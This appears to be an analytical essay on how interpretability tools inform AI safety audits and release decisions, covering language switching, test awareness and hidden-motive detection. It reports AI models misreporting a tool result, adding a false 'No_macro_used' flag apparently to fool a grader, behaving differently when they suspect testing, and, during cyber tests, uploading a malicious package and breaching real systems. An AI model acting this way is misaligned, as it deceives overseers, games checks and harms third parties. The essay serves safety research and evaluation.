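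They then took five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the NLA's texts. In each case, the texts named the right language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that named languages at random would not have been right every time.

Because these references came so early, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on the pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers later found training data like this, which is good confirmation because it existed independently of the NLA and anyone with access could read it. Retraining without those examples would show how much of the switching they caused. The decision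 about what to repair could rest on the data, so nobody had to understand how the verbalizer produced its text.

NLAs also helped with a fault the researchers call answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although its working gave 24. The researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers.

In another case, the cause was how the model processed a single prompt. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's texts, it had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer. The texts also referred to deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers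 took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supported the first part of this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's output, but more strongly to the earlier result. This check needed legible parts because the claim was about a mechanism, so someone had to see which features contributed to the answer and compare how much each contributed. A probe that predicted when the model would ignore a tool could have been very accurate without showing whether this explanation was correct.

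The graph did not test the claim about deception. A strong contribution from the 91 features is equally consistent with the model concealing the conflict and with it relying on its own arithmetic. Changing the system prompt would be a better test. The original prompt told the model to report results accurately, but also said that users could not see the tool's output. If the model mentioned the conflict when the prompt said users could see the output, that would suggest concealment. The researchers could also use a calculation too hard for the model to do without the tool. If the model ignores the tool because it has already worked out an answer, it should report whatever the tool returns for the harder calculation.

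### Judging whether a test can be trusted

A safety test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. One of Anthropic's simulations tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA produced the text "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

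To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model judged whether each resulting text referred to a test, and a single positive marked the whole transcript as aware. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts. Measured this way, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. According to Anthropic, awareness was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

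The method flagged two of 50 ordinary transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level. But two in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so the result for SWE-bench is more convincing than a result just above 5% would be. The measure is also sensitive to small errors because each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged. If the method wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts.

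Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, as described above.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
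- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and ordinary use, but argue that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way to all three changes.

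This objection works well against the first and third comparisons, because evaluations tend to look artificial and the rewriting made them look less so. Some of the texts counted as awareness also support it, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a collection of exam-style questions). A student who pastes in an old exam question would produce much the same format, and a model could recognise that format without concluding that it is being tested.

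The steering results fit the objection less well, because the two prompts differed in whether they said the model was being tested. When researchers add the difference between the prompts' activations and the NLA's texts then mention tests, this mostly shows that the NLA can detect what was added. Subtracting the difference is more informative, because the fall in awareness suggests that something similar was already present. But the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for artificial prompts. Researchers could separate the two by comparing genuine requests that look like exam questions with natural-looking requests that the model has been told are tests.

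Someone deciding whether to trust a test needs to know how an internal state affects the model's behaviour more than what to call that state. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, the test is misleading even if the model has no belief about being tested. The reviewer needs to suppress the state and check whether harmful behaviour becomes more common.

In more recent measurements, Anthropic tries to link awareness of being tested to behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with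 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, because a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice doesn't show what the model would have chosen without it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the 43% how much to discount the audit.

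### What a finding of absence requires

An auditor needs only one correct lead to find a fault, but a reviewer who clears a model for release needs reason to think the audit would have found a serious fault if there was one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit detects such a motive 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance only to 8.8%. Ten clean audits would lower it to 2.7% if they were independent. But audits that use the same NLA are not independent, because all ten could miss a motive that the verbalizer never puts into words.

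An NLA can miss a motive for several reasons. It reads only one layer, and in the auditing test the choice of layer determined whether the texts mentioned reward models at all. Like an SAE, it leaves part of the activation unexplained, and a concept in that part could go unnoticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. They also say a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

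On the blackmail test, the NLA method found awareness less often than the model stated it outright. Random sampling explains part of this gap, because the statement was only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's texts did not express awareness even at tokens next to the statement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the models' own training, and the alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four kinds of evidence not sharing a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, since it might have distorted the tests of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists as a limitation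 of the report that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

### What changed release decisions in 2026

Several of Anthropic's safety documents from 2026 include interpretability findings, but these findings are not the reasons given for its main decisions. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's ability to find security flaws in software. Anthropic did release Claude Mythos 5, although it reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

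On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

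Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of a simulation, because they regularly said so in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Much of the evidence for the new account came from resampling. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. Resampling gave a firmer result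 because it tested whether the stated belief controlled the model's actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and gives the uncertainty created by these incidents as the reason. The card covers its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they serve partly as a check on the behavioural tests.

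Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred back to the August risk report. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is still low, but describes Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold as "a function of vibes".

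Interpretability seems to have affected how much Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests and where its researchers looked for faults. It is harder to identify a release that Anthropic stopped or allowed because of interpretability.

### When there is no independent check

The language-switching case and the arithmetic part of the tool-result case both support the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to treat NLA texts as hypotheses. An opaque verbalizer is acceptable if its texts are treated this way, because they are never the final evidence.

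Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed", because the only known answers about hidden goals and strategic deception are those that researchers plant in test models. They also worry that a regulator might treat the absence of alarming text as proof of innocence.

One finding about Mythos Preview contains both kinds of claim. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Anyone can see from the script that the variable is false, but only the NLA's texts described it as a trick to mislead a grader. An auditor could test this description by telling the model that nobody would grade the script and checking whether it still added the variable. If it did, the claim about a grader would look less likely, although the model might not have believed the auditor.

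Šekrst and Geld want the standard of proof to rise with the harm a mistake could cause. They suggest measuring how often an NLA's texts are wrong about the input, which readers can check, and assuming that its claims about the model's reasoning are wrong at least as often. The true error rate for those claims could be higher or lower, but the assumption would discourage readers from trusting them more than the claims they can check. In an audit, Šekrst and Geld would also require a claim about a state's purpose to pass an intervention test before auditors record it.

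The investigation of Mythos 5 shows that some checks on deception are possible despite their objection. The researchers could not observe what the model believed, but they could change the evidence and see whether its actions followed its stated belief. They could do this because they already had a harmful transcript to rerun. Anthropic's auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Even with the transcript, a new type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

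The objection is therefore strongest before release, when reviewers have no particular action to explain. At that stage, an NLA text about a hidden goal is worth investigating, but a set of texts that never mentions one is weak evidence of safety. That evidence would be stronger if developers planted various hidden goals in copies of the model and published how often the same audit, with the same layers and number of tokens, found them. That rate might still be too optimistic, because planted goals could be easier to find than goals that training produced by accident.
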